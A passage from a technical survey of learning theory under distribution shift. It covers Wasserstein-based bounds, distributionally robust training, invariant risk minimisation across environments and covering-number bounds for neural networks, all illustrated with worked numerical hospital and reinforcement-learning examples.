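because moving probability over a distance r changes its contribution by at most Lr per unit of probability. (This L limits how much a predictor's loss varies between environments, whereas the L in the covering argument limited how much the loss varied between predictors.)

If hospital size is measured on a scale where rural hospitals lie at 0.2 and large ones at 0.8, turning P into Q means moving 45% of the probability a distance of 0.6, so W(P,Q) = 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. The table compares the four bounds on L_Q(f), with L = 0.4 for the last.

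| Bound | If L_P(f) = 0.02 | If L_P(f) = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio, κ = 10 | 0.20 | 2.50 |
| Total variation, 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| KL divergence, 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Wasserstein distance, 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The Wasserstein bound is the smallest in both columns, but it needs the strongest assumption. With L = 0.4, it requires error rates in rural and large hospitals to differ by at most 0.24. If rural hospitals used the opposite code for "tumour" and "no tumour", the error rate could jump from 0 to 1 between hospitals of nearly the same size, and no useful L would exist.

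The analyst also has to choose a distance between environments. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) represents each environment by its data distribution and uses the Wasserstein distance between these distributions. This choice requires a distance between individual observations, such as two image patches, but not a scale for comparing environments, such as hospital size.

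Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, combine the Wasserstein bound with the covering argument. Their theorem concerns individual observations, but it also applies to environments if the learner can measure the loss in each training environment exactly. With high probability, the predictor f with the lowest training loss satisfies

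L_Q(f) ≤ min_g L_P(g) + L·W(P,Q) + sampling error

The covering numbers appear only in the sampling error, which is of order 1/√n when the chaining integral is finite.

The shift term can be exact. Let a single number z describe each environment, and let the learner choose a number x between 0 and 1, with loss |1 − xz|. All training environments have z = 1, so the learner picks x = 1 and has no loss. If all test environments have z = 3, its loss there is 2, which equals L·W(P,Q) because L = 1 and W(P,Q) = 2. Choosing x = 1/3 would have given no loss in the test environments, but the training data give no reason to choose it.

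In reinforcement learning, small differences between environments can build up over an episode. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) bounds the distance between the situations an agent meets at step h in training and in deployment. The bound is the distance between the starting situations plus h − 1 times a term for the difference in dynamics. Summed over 20 steps, the dynamics part of the bound is 190 times that term. The bound grows linearly with h only if the dynamics do not magnify small differences. If each step doubles them, an initial difference of 0.001 exceeds 1 after ten steps.

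### Training for the worst distribution in a ball

Instead of minimising the loss under P and hoping that Q is close, the learner can prepare for every distribution near P. Distributionally robust training chooses the predictor f that minimises

max L_Q′(f) over all Q′ within distance r of P

In practice, the training environments stand in for P. The set of distributions is called a ball, and r is its radius.

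In the earlier example, predictor A has an error rate of 0.3 in every environment, while predictor B has an error rate of 0 in one half of the environments and 0.5 in the other. Ordinary training tends to select B. Within a KL divergence of 0.1, the worst distribution for B gives the half with errors a probability of 0.72, which raises B's error rate to 0.36. A's stays at 0.3, so robust training selects A. With a radius below 0.02, robust training would still select B.

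The learner does not have to search through all the distributions in a KL ball. Matymov and colleagues give a standard formula for the worst-case loss in a ball of radius ρ:

min over λ > 0 of ( ρ + log E_{e∼P}[ exp(λ L_e(f)) ] ) / λ

The exponential gives extra weight to environments where the loss is high. But a KL ball around the training environments contains only reweighted versions of them, so at a large enough radius, robust training becomes min-max training on those environments. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions that include unseen environments. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) uses a Wasserstein ball around a distribution over tasks to model an adversary who shifts the tasks a language model has to learn from examples in its prompt.

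If Q lies in the ball, the robust predictor's loss under Q is at most its worst-case loss over the ball, which is the lowest any predictor can achieve. Suppose one predictor has a loss of 0.10 under P that can rise by 2 per unit of Wasserstein distance, while another has a loss of 0.11 that can rise by only 0.5. Ordinary training picks the first, whose loss can reach 0.50 at a distance of 0.2. Robust training with a radius of 0.2 picks the second and guarantees a loss of at most 0.21. Robust training raises the loss under P only slightly here because a predictor exists that fits P almost as well and is much less sensitive to shift.

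The general bound of Li, Mao and colleagues describes the trade-off for any radius:

L_Q(f) ≤ min_g L_P(g) + L·max(W(P,Q) − r, 0) + Λ_r + sampling error

A larger radius reduces the shift term, which is zero once the ball contains Q, but increases Λ_r, the amount by which the loss of the best predictor for P can rise within the ball. If Λ_r equals Lr, its largest possible value, the two terms add up to at least L·W(P,Q), so the bound is no better than the one for plain training. This happens in the example with loss |1 − xz|. For any radius below 1, robust and plain training both give x = 1, which has a loss of 2 when z = 3.

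Robust satisficing, a related method, does better in that example. It sets a tolerable loss under P instead of a radius, then minimises the rate at which the loss can grow with distance. With a tolerance of 0.6, it picks x = 0.4, which has a loss of 0.6 when z = 1 but 0.2 when z = 3. Accepting the loss of 0.6 at z = 1 is worthwhile only if a large upward shift is likely.

Li, Mao and colleagues also simulated ten shops that order stock before they know demand, with demand higher in testing than in the training data. Both robust methods generally led to lower costs for the shops than plain training when the assumed shift was smaller than the true one. When the assumed shift was too large and advance orders were cheap, distributionally robust training led the shops to order so much stock that their costs were considerably higher than with plain training.

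Robust reinforcement learning has a further difficulty, because the agent needs experience of situations that may be rare in training and common after the shift. A robot that rarely slips in training gets little practice at recovering. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, measure this difficulty with a ratio C. They divide the agent's probability of reaching a situation under the worst dynamics in the ball by its probability under the training dynamics, and take the largest value over all policies, steps and situations. Over K training episodes, the total shortfall from the best robust policy grows like √(CK). They prove a matching lower bound and construct problems with A actions in which C is 4^A. With ten actions, C is about a million and the shortfall is about a thousand times larger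 than with C = 1, ignoring other factors. A larger radius allows more extreme dynamics and so tends to raise C.

### Who chooses the radius

The training data cannot determine the right radius, because they contain no information about Q. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that the size of the shift is generally unknown and that many methods rely on heuristic or even arbitrary choices. It places the training examples in each group along a line, holds out the 20% at either end in turn, and picks the radius with the best minority-group accuracy on the held-out examples. This prepares the predictor for shifts that resemble the variation already in the training data. If all the training hospitals treat only adults, no such split will imitate a move to a children's hospital.

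Other methods use past errors to set the radius. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets it near a high quantile of forecasting errors and adds a penalty to keep it from growing too large. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) treats a radius as large enough if the worst-case cost bound holds in a target share of data batches. If no radius on the initial list meets the target, the procedure keeps doubling the largest one. In the paper's purchasing problem, demand lies between 0 and 1, so a radius of 1 includes every possible distribution of demand. The safe decision is then to buy the maximum amount, which meets the target but does not depend on the data.

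Some theorems instead choose the radius to allow for sampling error when P and Q are the same. The ball is centred on the sample and must be large enough to contain the true P. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that in d dimensions this radius shrinks only like n^(−1/d), and that this rate is the best possible in general. In ten dimensions, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as many samples. Li, Mao and colleagues avoid this rate by bounding errors in expected loss instead of the distance between distributions. But a radius that shrinks to zero as n grows offers no protection against a shift of fixed size.

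People who know where the predictor will be used should therefore choose the radius. A health service might measure how much its hospitals have differed in the past, then judge how much more a new one could plausibly differ.

### Bounds through the nearest training environment

If the concern is one particular test environment, a bound can do without P and Q altogether. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a bound for a single policy trained on several tasks. It makes two assumptions. The policy must be within ε_train of the best policy in every training environment, and the value of any policy must change at most L times as fast as the distance between environments. If r is the distance from the test environment to the nearest training environment, then

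regret in the test environment ≤ ε_train + 2Lr

The proof compares the trained policy with the best policy for the test environment. Using this best policy in the nearest training environment instead lowers its value by at most Lr. The trained policy is at most ε_train worse than it there. Using the trained policy in the test environment instead lowers its value by at most another Lr.

This guarantee is instance-optimal and holds for every environment within distance r of a training environment. It is consistent with the impossibility result of Ye and colleagues, because in their family of environments with opposed actions, no single policy is near-optimal in every training environment. When environments conflict in this way, ε_train is large and the bound is uninformative.

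The constant L can also be very large. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the agent discounts future rewards so that it effectively looks T steps ahead. If the rewards in two environments differ by at most a per step, and the probabilities of the next situation differ by at most b in total variation, then the value of any policy differs by at most

aT + bT(T − 1)

With T = 100, values range from 0 to 100. If b is 0.01, the formula allows a difference of 99 even when the rewards are identical, so the regret bound is uninformative. If b is 0.001, the regret is at most 19.8 plus ε_train.

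Hidaoui and colleagues point out that the smoothness assumption may fail when tasks differ in abrupt, combinatorial ways. In a simulated warehouse, for example, moving one shelf might block the only path to the exit. They also cannot compute the true distance between tasks, so in their experiments they describe each task by two numbers, which for warehouses are the shelf count and the robot count. Two warehouses with different layouts can therefore have a measured distance of zero, even though a policy that works in one may fail in the other.

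*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) similarly uses the nearest training environment. It bounds the test loss by that environment's training loss, its generalisation gap, and a term for its distance from the test environment. The distance term relies on a causal assumption about what stays the same between environments. The next section examines assumptions of this kind.

### The cost of covering the environments

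To use the nearest-environment bound for a whole space of environments, the learner needs every environment in the space to be close to a training environment. Suppose k numbers between 0 and 1 describe each environment, such as the gravity and friction in a simulator. Dividing each scale into ten parts gives 10^k cells of side 0.1. With one training environment in each cell, every environment differs from some training environment by at most 0.1 in each number. This requires 100 training environments for k = 2 and 10^10 for k = 10.

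These figures assume that the learner can place an environment in each cell. If environments are instead drawn at random from P, and all 100 cells are equally likely, it takes about 519 draws on average to reach every cell. Reaching a cell with probability 0.1% takes 1,000 draws on average, and a cell with zero probability under P stays empty.

Knowing how the environment changes with its parameters reduces the number of training environments needed. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses the derivatives of the rewards and dynamics to approximate nearby environments, so the error grows with the square of the distance. If all constants are 1, an error of 0.01 requires cells of side 0.1 instead of 0.01. For k = 10, this reduces the number of cells from 10^20 to 10^10, which is still far too many.

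Covering a class of predictors involves the same geometry, but the generalisation bound depends only on the logarithm of that cover's size, whereas it depends directly on the number of cells in the environment space.

| Number of parameters | Size of a cover at 0.1 | Contribution if the parameters describe predictors | Training environments needed if they describe environments |
|---|---|---|---|
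| 2 | 100 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 11.5 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 23 | 10^10 |

This difference arises because one training environment provides evidence about every predictor, but only about environments similar to it. The learner can evaluate all 10^10 predictors in a ten-parameter cover in the same hospital, and under the union bound the number of hospitals needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of predictors. Polynomial covering numbers therefore limit how many environments are needed to learn from many predictors, but they don't reduce the number needed to cover the space of environments. A guarantee for new draws from P doesn't require covering that space because it allows high loss in parts that P rarely reaches, but Q may give those parts much more weight.

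A small cover of the environments can also help with guarantees under P. Dwork and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in a predictor's error rate between them, over all predictors in the class with an error rate of at most τ in at least one of the two. Their Theorem 6.1 states that the domain shattering dimension d, with threshold τ and margin α, is at most the number of environments in an α/2-cover.

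The proof shows that a shattered set cannot contain two environments close to the same member of the cover. If a predictor has an error rate below τ − α in the first environment, it has an error rate below τ − α/2 in the member of the cover, and so below τ in the second environment. But shattering requires some predictor with an error rate below τ − α in the first and above τ in the second. The shattered set therefore has at most as many environments as the cover has members.

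The number of environments needed for a most-environments guarantee is roughly proportional to d, so it again scales with the number of cells in the cover. For a ten-parameter space with 10^10 cells, this makes the theorem much weaker than the earlier bound based on the VC dimension v. That bound is of order v log(1/α), or about 115 before constants when v = 50 and α = 0.1.

The theorem is most useful when environments are alike. Suppose all hospitals follow the same rule for labelling patches, and each kind of patch is between 0.9 and 1/0.9 times as common in any hospital as in a reference population. A predictor's error rates in two hospitals then differ by a factor of at most 1/0.81. With τ = 0.3, they differ by at most 0.07 if the predictor meets the threshold in one of the hospitals. A single hospital therefore covers all the others at that precision, and d is at most 1 for any margin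 of 0.15 or more, however complex the class of predictors.

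## Guarantees that rest on structure shared by all environments

Bounds based on distance weaken as the test environment moves away from the training environments. A guarantee can hold at any distance if some relation between inputs and the right output is the same in every environment and the predictor relies only on that relation. The learner has to find out which relation is stable.

### One stable and one spurious feature

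Suppose there are two clues to whether a patch contains tumour, cell shape and stain colour, and their errors are independent. Shape is right for 75% of patches in every hospital. Colour is right for 90% at the first training hospital and 80% at the second, but only 10% at the test hospital, where the staining is different. These numbers come from *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021), where the clues are the shape and colour of handwritten digits.

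A predictor trained on the pooled data follows colour whenever the clues disagree. Its error rates are 10% and 20% at the training hospitals and 90% at the test hospital. Min-max training does no better, because colour's highest training error, 20%, is below shape's 25%. But the training data contain evidence against colour. The table shows how often a patch contains tumour when the clues point to it, assuming half of all patches contain tumour.

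| Clues pointing to tumour | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 90% | 80% |
| Both | 96% | 92% |

Only the first row is the same at both training hospitals. Invariant prediction keeps features whose relation to the label is the same in all training environments, so here it uses shape alone. Its error rate is 25% at all three hospitals, which is worse than colour's 15% average in training but far better than colour's 90% at the third hospital. Kamath and colleagues prove that, in this model, any two environments are enough to exclude colour if its reliability differs between them. Merging the two training datasets would hide that difference.

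The idea has a causal motivation. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which X₁ causes the outcome Y, and Y causes X₂. A new environment may change how X₁ arises or how X₂ responds to Y, but Y still depends on X₁ in the same way, so the best linear predictor from X₁ alone always has a coefficient of 1. If the predictor uses both variables, the best weight on X₂ is σ²/(σ² + 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise in Y. This weight is 0.91 when σ² = 10 and 0.95 when σ² = 20. In an environment that fixed X₂ at a million, any predictor with such a weight would be very inaccurate.

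An earlier method, invariant causal prediction, searches for sets of variables that leave prediction errors with the same distribution in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the search grows exponentially with the number of variables, and that single pixels are not meaningful causes. Their own method, invariant risk minimisation, learns a representation Φ of the input together with a predictor w that acts on Φ. It minimises the total training loss

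Σ L_e(w∘Φ), subject to: w is the best predictor on top of Φ in every training environment e

For squared error, the constraint means that the average outcome for a given value of Φ is the same in all training environments where that value occurs.

This problem is hard to solve exactly, so the practical version replaces the constraint with a penalty, which tests only whether multiplying all predictions by a constant would reduce the loss in any training environment. Kamath and colleagues show that this test can be too weak. Suppose shape is right 90% of the time and colour is right 80% and 75% of the time at the two training hospitals. The exact method uses only shape, and its loss (half the squared error) is 0.18 everywhere. With the penalty at its strictest, the practical version uses a mixture of shape and colour that passes the test. At a hospital where colour is right 10% of the time,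 its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training. Adding more training hospitals does not help if colour is right more than 72% of the time in all of them.

Sampling error is another difficulty, because exact invariance rarely holds in finite data. In one example with three environments, Kamath and colleagues shift the clues' error rates by at most half a percentage point. After that shift, only a predictor that ignores its input passes the check exactly.

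### Counting environments in linear models

Two hospitals were enough above because there was only one spurious feature. With several, a combination of them can look stable. Suppose that in tumour patches, colour scores average 2 at the first hospital and 1 at the second, while brightness scores average 1 at the first and 2 at the second. In other patches, the averages have the opposite sign. Each feature changes between hospitals, but at both hospitals their sum averages 3 in tumour patches and −3 in other patches. If the noise is also the same at both, the sum passes the test for invariance, even though its relationship to tumours could reverse at a third hospital.

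Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show exactly how many training environments invariant risk minimisation needs in the following model. Given the label, all features are normally distributed. The stable features have the same distribution in every environment, while the s spurious features have means and a common variance that depend on the environment. The learner has unlimited data from each environment and observes a linear mixture of all the features, from which it could in principle recover them. Apart from degenerate cases, invariant risk minimisation finds the best predictor based on stable features if and only if the number of environments n is greater than s.

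A combination of spurious features with weights p must satisfy p·μ_e = cσ_e² in every training environment to look stable, where μ_e contains the features' means, σ_e² is their variance and c is a constant. For n environments and s spurious features, this gives n linear equations in s unknowns, which have a solution whenever n ≤ s and the means are linearly independent. Adding the combination to the stable features lowers the training loss, so the method includes it. With five hospitals, the guarantee covers at most four spurious features. With 1,000 spurious features, it needs 1,001 environments. The earlier theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, for linear regression without normal distributions, requires about d − r + d/r environments, where d is the number of observed dimensions and r is the number the representation keeps. With 1,000 spurious and ten stable features, this is about 1,100.

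Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, reduce the number of training environments needed to the order of log s. They keep the linear mixture and unlimited data, but assume that the covariance matrix of the spurious features in each environment has a random component GGᵀ, where the entries of G are independent standard normals. Their method looks for combinations of features whose covariances, given the label, match across environments. Stable features always match, and the method can detect spurious ones because the random component makes their covariances differ.

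The saving comes from removing spurious features in stages. For k spurious combinations to survive, their covariances must match, which imposes about k² conditions per environment. Choosing the combinations leaves only k(s − k) free numbers, so about s/k environments are enough to make a match very unlikely. Ensuring in one step that no spurious combination survives would take about s environments, but halving the number of spurious dimensions takes only a few. The method therefore halves the number repeatedly, using a fresh group of environments each time, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 spurious features. The count of log s omits further logarithmic factors in the size of each group.

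The proof relies on polynomial covering numbers. The possible sets of k combinations have an ε-cover with at most (C√k/ε)^(k(s−k)) members, where C is a constant. For each member, the probability of an accidental match falls exponentially with nk², and a union bound extends this to the whole cover. So the exponent k(s − k) determines how many environments are needed, as p did in the covering argument, but each environment now supplies about k² pieces of evidence instead of one.

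Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation can still fail in this model when n ≤ s. But the random covariances make the problem unusually easy for methods that exploit them. Chen and colleagues mention a simple algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments, though it depends too much on the model to be useful elsewhere. Matching covariances also requires a stronger kind of invariance. If one hospital sees more advanced tumours, the distribution of cell shapes among tumour patches changes, so cell shape fails the matching test even if it indicates tumour just as reliably as before.

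### Nonlinear features

Arjovsky and colleagues were unable to extend their theorem to nonlinear representations, and Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the approach can fail with such representations. They construct a flexible predictor that uses only stable features on inputs typical of the training environments but adds the spurious ones on all other inputs. With 1,000 spurious features, their formula allows a definition of "typical" that excludes fewer than one training input in 10^13. No realistic dataset would then be enough to tell this predictor from the correct one.

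But at a hospital whose spurious features differ enough from those in training, nearly all inputs are atypical. If the spurious correlations are also strongly reversed, the predictor's error rate is about 97.5% or higher. The theorem shows only that the penalty is almost no reason to reject this predictor, not that training would find it. Ruling it out would require training environments that roughly cover the space of spurious features, which is impractical when there are more than a few.

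### Invariant policies

*Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to one-step decisions, such as choosing a dose of the blood thinner warfarin. The reward depends on the action, on observed features of the patient and on hidden factors such as genes. If the observed features account for all the differences in reward between environments, pooling the data is optimal and invariance is unnecessary, but hidden factors can make pooling fail.

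In their example, a hidden factor U affects the reward, and the observed feature X₁ equals γU plus noise, where γ depends on the environment. A second observed feature, X₂, has a stable relation to the reward. Suppose one action has an average reward of X₂ + U and the other has an average reward of −(X₂ + U), and that X₂, U and the noise in X₁ are independent standard normal variables. With γ = 1 in training, the best policy uses both features and averages a reward of 0.98. In a test environment with γ = −1, X₁ is negatively correlated with U, and the same policy averages only 0.33. A policy that uses X₂ alone averages 0.80 in both environments.

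Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the best invariant policy does at least as well in every environment as always choosing the same action. It also has the highest worst-case reward of all policies under two conditions. Every hidden factor must affect the reward directly, and every environment must have a counterpart where the observed features have the same distribution but the unstable ones carry no information about the hidden factors. The second condition matters because ignoring the unstable features could be a mistake if they were useful in every possible environment.

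If doctors used X₁ to choose past doses, the environment affected the reward through their choices, so in a test for invariance even X₂'s relation to the reward can appear to change between environments. Saengkyongam and colleagues correct for this by resampling the records to imitate a policy that uses only the features under test.

### Similar environments that are still hard to learn

A good common policy may exist but be infeasible to find. Malik and colleagues prove this with a binary tree of depth H, in which the agent goes left or right at each step. The tree is the same in every environment. Only the rewards vary between environments, each by at most O(1/H).

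Halfway down, the tree splits into about 2^(H/2) subtrees. In each environment, every subtree contains one path with a total reward of 1. This path is in the same position in all but one of the subtrees, and that position changes from one environment to the next. In the remaining subtree, the rewarded path is the same in every environment. Following it always earns 1, whereas any other fixed path earns at most 2/H on average.

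Any single environment is easy to solve. The agent picks any subtree, searches a manageable number of places for the start of the rewarded path, and follows it to the end. To find the path that works in every environment, the agent has to find the special subtree, and nothing it observes in the other subtrees indicates where that is. With H = 60, there are about 500 million subtrees to check. Malik and colleagues state that the work required is of order 2^H when there are two actions, but this construction supports only about 2^(H/2), because one well-chosen check per subtree is nearly always enough.

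The result holds even if the agent can jump to any point in the tree. It is consistent with Ye and colleagues' bound on the number of environments, because their method also needs a number of episodes that grows with the number of situations. The tree has about 2^H situations. Differences between environments are harmless only if they are much smaller than 1/H.

Malik and colleagues obtain a positive result under the stronger condition that one policy is near-optimal in every environment from every situation, not just from the start. The tree violates this condition because the best action in most subtrees depends on the environment.

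The algorithm builds a sequence of actions one step at a time. At each step, it samples environments, tries every action and estimates the highest reward attainable afterwards in each environment. It then fixes the action with the highest average estimate across the sampled environments. In the tree, this fails at the first step, because a reward of 1 is attainable after either action in every environment. Under the stronger condition, the shared policy can collect nearly all of the attainable reward in every environment, so the action with the highest average is a good one.

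With A actions and H steps, the algorithm samples (H²/ε²) log(2HA/δ) environments at each step. For H = 20, A = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 323,000 per step, or 6.5 million in total. The resulting policy is within ε + 3αH + 3βH of the best average value, where α is the shared policy's largest shortfall in any situation and β is the error in estimating attainable rewards. When H = 20, an α of just 0.01 adds 0.6 to this bound, and values range only from 0 to 1. Rewards may differ between environments by any amount, but the theorem applies only if all environments have the same situations and deterministic dynamics.

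### Does the invariance hold elsewhere?

Training data can refute a proposed invariance but cannot confirm that it holds in unseen environments. Shape might be equally reliable at every training hospital but misleading at a children's hospital. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore explicitly assume that any invariance found in the training environments holds in every environment.

Kamath and colleagues show that such a premise is needed even with many training environments. They construct a family of environments, indexed by a number between 0 and 1, whose probabilities change continuously with the index. A learner trained on every environment with an index below 1/4 can still find an invariance that fails above 1/4.

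If inputs and outputs take finitely many values, however, and the probabilities are analytic functions of the index (functions with convergent power series), almost any two environments are enough to identify every invariance that holds throughout the family. A non-constant analytic function almost never takes the same value at two randomly chosen points, so a relation that is the same in two such environments is almost certainly the same in all of them. This result applies to the exact form of invariant risk minimisation, but using it for real hospitals again requires assuming that they form such a family.

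Defenders of invariance can reply that knowledge from outside the training data can also support the premise. A pathologist may know that staining depends on the laboratory's chemicals, while cell shape reflects the disease. Arjovsky and colleagues use such knowledge to define the set of environments as all interventions that leave the average outcome for given causes unchanged. A laboratory could also gather evidence by staining neighbouring slices of the same tissue in several ways and checking which features still predict the diagnosis. This would test invariance to staining, but not to differences between adults and children.

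The choice of training environments also matters. Arjovsky and colleagues note that random subsets of one dataset differ too little to be informative, while splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can create spurious correlations or destroy the stable relation.

Recent work reduces how much the learner must know in advance. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* considers three causal structures that require different invariances. If the outcome (such as a disease) causes the features, the features' distribution given the outcome should be the same in every environment. If the features cause the outcome, the outcome's distribution given the features should be the same. If hidden causes affect both, the overall distribution of the learned features should be the same. Enforcing the wrong invariance can discard information the predictor needs.

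The method measures how far a representation violates each of the three conditions and gives the most weight to the one it violates least. It must also keep the prediction error low, since a representation that did not depend on its input would satisfy the first and third conditions perfectly. The method removes the need to know the causal structure, but the true structure must be one of the three, and the training environments must differ in enough ways to show which one. The method also assumes that environments act through hidden causes and do not directly alter the relation between features and outcome.

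## Covering numbers of neural networks

The worked examples for covering bounds used a class with 50 dimensions, but neural networks have millions or billions of weights. The polynomial assumption is still easy to prove for a network of fixed size with bounded weights. But the exponent in the proof is the number of weights, so the bound is useful only with far more environments than anyone has.

### Counting weights

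Take a network with W weights, each between −B and B. Suppose that changing every weight by at most r changes the output by at most Λr on any input. As with linear predictors, a cover of the weights then gives a cover of the networks. We can divide the range of each weight into BΛ/ε intervals, rounded up, each of length at most 2ε/Λ. The networks whose weights all lie at midpoints of these intervals form an ε-cover.

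For ε up to BΛ, rounding up at most doubles the number of intervals, so

N(ε) ≤ (2BΛ/ε)^W

These are polynomial covering numbers with p = W and A = 2BΛ.

With a million weights, A = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, log(A/ε) is 11.5, so the metric entropy is at most 11.5 million. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 then requires 11.5 million / (2 × 0.1²), or about 6 × 10^8 environments, even ignoring the approximation error. Procgen's 200 training levels are enough to guarantee this gap at 95% confidence only for a single policy fixed in advance.

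If the training loss is zero, the faster 1/n bound applies, which reduces the requirement to about 115 million environments. More and colleagues similarly argue that the complexity of the whole class is too coarse a measure when training reaches low error, and they bound the complexity of the low-loss functions instead.

A = 1,000 is also optimistic for a deep network. In a ReLU network, each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, or zero if that sum is negative. For D layers of at most k units and inputs between 0 and 1, Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, use the value

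Λ = D (k+1)^D B^(D−1)

Λ grows exponentially with depth because each layer can multiply an earlier error by about kB. The metric entropy is then at most

W · [ log(2D) + D log((k+1)B) + log(1/ε) ]

so depth multiplies the number of weights. Ten layers of 316 units have about a million weights. With B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bracket is 65 instead of 11.5, and a gap of 0.1 takes about 3.3 billion environments.

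A cleverer cover of the whole class would not remove the factor of depth. Ou and Bölcskei consider all networks of width at most k and depth at most D, where both limits are at least 60. They prove that the metric entropy lies between c and C times

k²D · log( (k+1)^D B^D / ε )

The lower bound holds even if distance is the average difference over uniformly distributed inputs. The two bounds determine how the entropy grows but not how large it is, because the proof gives c as about 10^(−8) and C as 30. For k = D = 100, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the entropy could be anywhere from 5 nats to 14 billion nats.

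The lower bound comes from zigzag functions whose number of corners is proportional to k²D and whose heights can vary independently. Part of the depth factor comes from the size of the outputs, which can reach the order of (kB)^D and so allow many different heights. But depth also matters for classifiers, which use only the sign of the output. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2019) shows that their VC dimension can also be of order W·D, up to a logarithmic factor.

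Doron-Arad and colleagues derive a cover of the same form for networks with other activation functions, and use it to bound total loss when some network in the class is correct in every round. For absolute error, a million weights and A = 1,000, the bound is about 46 million. The loss in each round is at most 1, so the bound is uninformative for about the first 46 million rounds.

Another approach lets the network grow more slowly than the data. Anancharoenkij and Ponnoprat (2026), in *Conditional Counterfactual Mean Embeddings*, estimate how the outcomes of a treatment vary among patients with given characteristics. In one of their theorems, W·D grows like n^(1/(b+1)), where b is twice the smoothness of the outcome distribution divided by the number of characteristics. The squared error from fitting the network then shrinks like n^(−b/(b+1)), up to logarithmic factors. For b = 2 and n =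 1,000,000 patients, W·D is about 100 before constants, so the theorem applies to networks far smaller than those in common use.

### Policies and compounding errors

For policies that choose actions at random, the earlier argument needed a cover finer by a factor proportional to the episode length H. This adds only about log H per weight to the entropy. Other kinds of policy can add much more.

A policy that always takes the highest-scoring action can switch actions after a tiny change in its weights if two scores are nearly equal. A cover of the scores is then not a cover of the behaviour. Doron-Arad and colleagues give an extreme example for prediction under exact-match loss, which counts every inexact answer as a full error. Networks with one input, two hidden units and weights of at most 1 can represent functions that drop from a small value ε to zero near any chosen point. All these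 functions are within ε of zero under absolute error, but any two different ones are at distance 1 under exact-match loss, and an adversary can force unlimited errors on this class.

When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, small differences can also grow during an episode. Suppose that the next situation changes by at most a per unit change in the current situation, and by at most b per unit change in the action. Suppose also that each policy's action changes by at most ℓ per unit change in the situation. If two policies differ by at most ε in every situation, the situations they reach differ by at most bε after one step. After h steps, they differ by at most

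bε (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(h−1)), where ρ = a + bℓ

Keeping this difference below ε requires a finer cover. The table shows the extra entropy per weight for b = 1.

| ρ | 20 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 8.8 | 406 |

When ρ is below 1, the robot's deviations shrink over time, and longer episodes do not increase the bound on metric entropy. When ρ is above 1, the bound grows in proportion to episode length, much as it does with depth. A deep network can make ρ very large, because ℓ may grow exponentially with depth.

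### Sparse and quantised networks

If only s of the W weights are non-zero, a cover needs to specify which ones they are and what values they take. The entropy is then at most about

s · [ log(eW/s) + log(A/ε) ]

Pruning a network from a million weights to 10,000 reduces the entropy from 11.5 million to about 171,000 when log(A/ε) is 11.5. The bound then guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 with 8.6 million environments. For a network pruned after training, the bound holds only if the pruned version is deployed.

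If quantisation limits each of the W weights to q possible values, there are at most q^W networks of a given architecture. The entropy is then at most W log q at every precision, without the factor of depth. Four-bit weights have 16 possible values, so the entropy is at most about 2.8 million for a million weights. A generalisation gap of 0.1 still takes about 140 million environments.

The factor of depth returns if the quantised class has to approximate every network with real-valued weights, because Ou and Bölcskei prove that the number of bits per weight must then grow in proportion to D log((k+1)B). For the ten-layer network, their construction uses 94 bits after the binary point to guarantee an error of at most 0.01. Many trained networks are far from this worst case and lose little accuracy with four or eight bits per weight. *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (2024) explains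 that depth can also make up for coarse weights, because multiplying small numbers across layers produces even smaller ones, which gives a finer numerical resolution than adding numbers within a layer.

### Bounding norms

A network with many weights may still be simple if its weights are small. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, measure the size of each layer i in two ways. The spectral norm, at most s_i, is the largest factor by which the layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. The second measure, at most b_i, compares the layer with a reference matrix chosen in advance, such as zero. It takes the length of the change in each unit's incoming weights and adds up these lengths. For ReLU networks of width k and inputs with root-mean-square length 1, their theorem gives

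log N(ε) ≤ ( log(2k²) / ε² ) · Π s_i² · ( Σ (b_i/s_i)^(2/3) )³

where distance is the root-mean-square difference on the training inputs. This is polynomial entropy with exponent 2, not polynomial covering numbers. The number of weights appears only through log(2k²), and the constant A now contains the norms.

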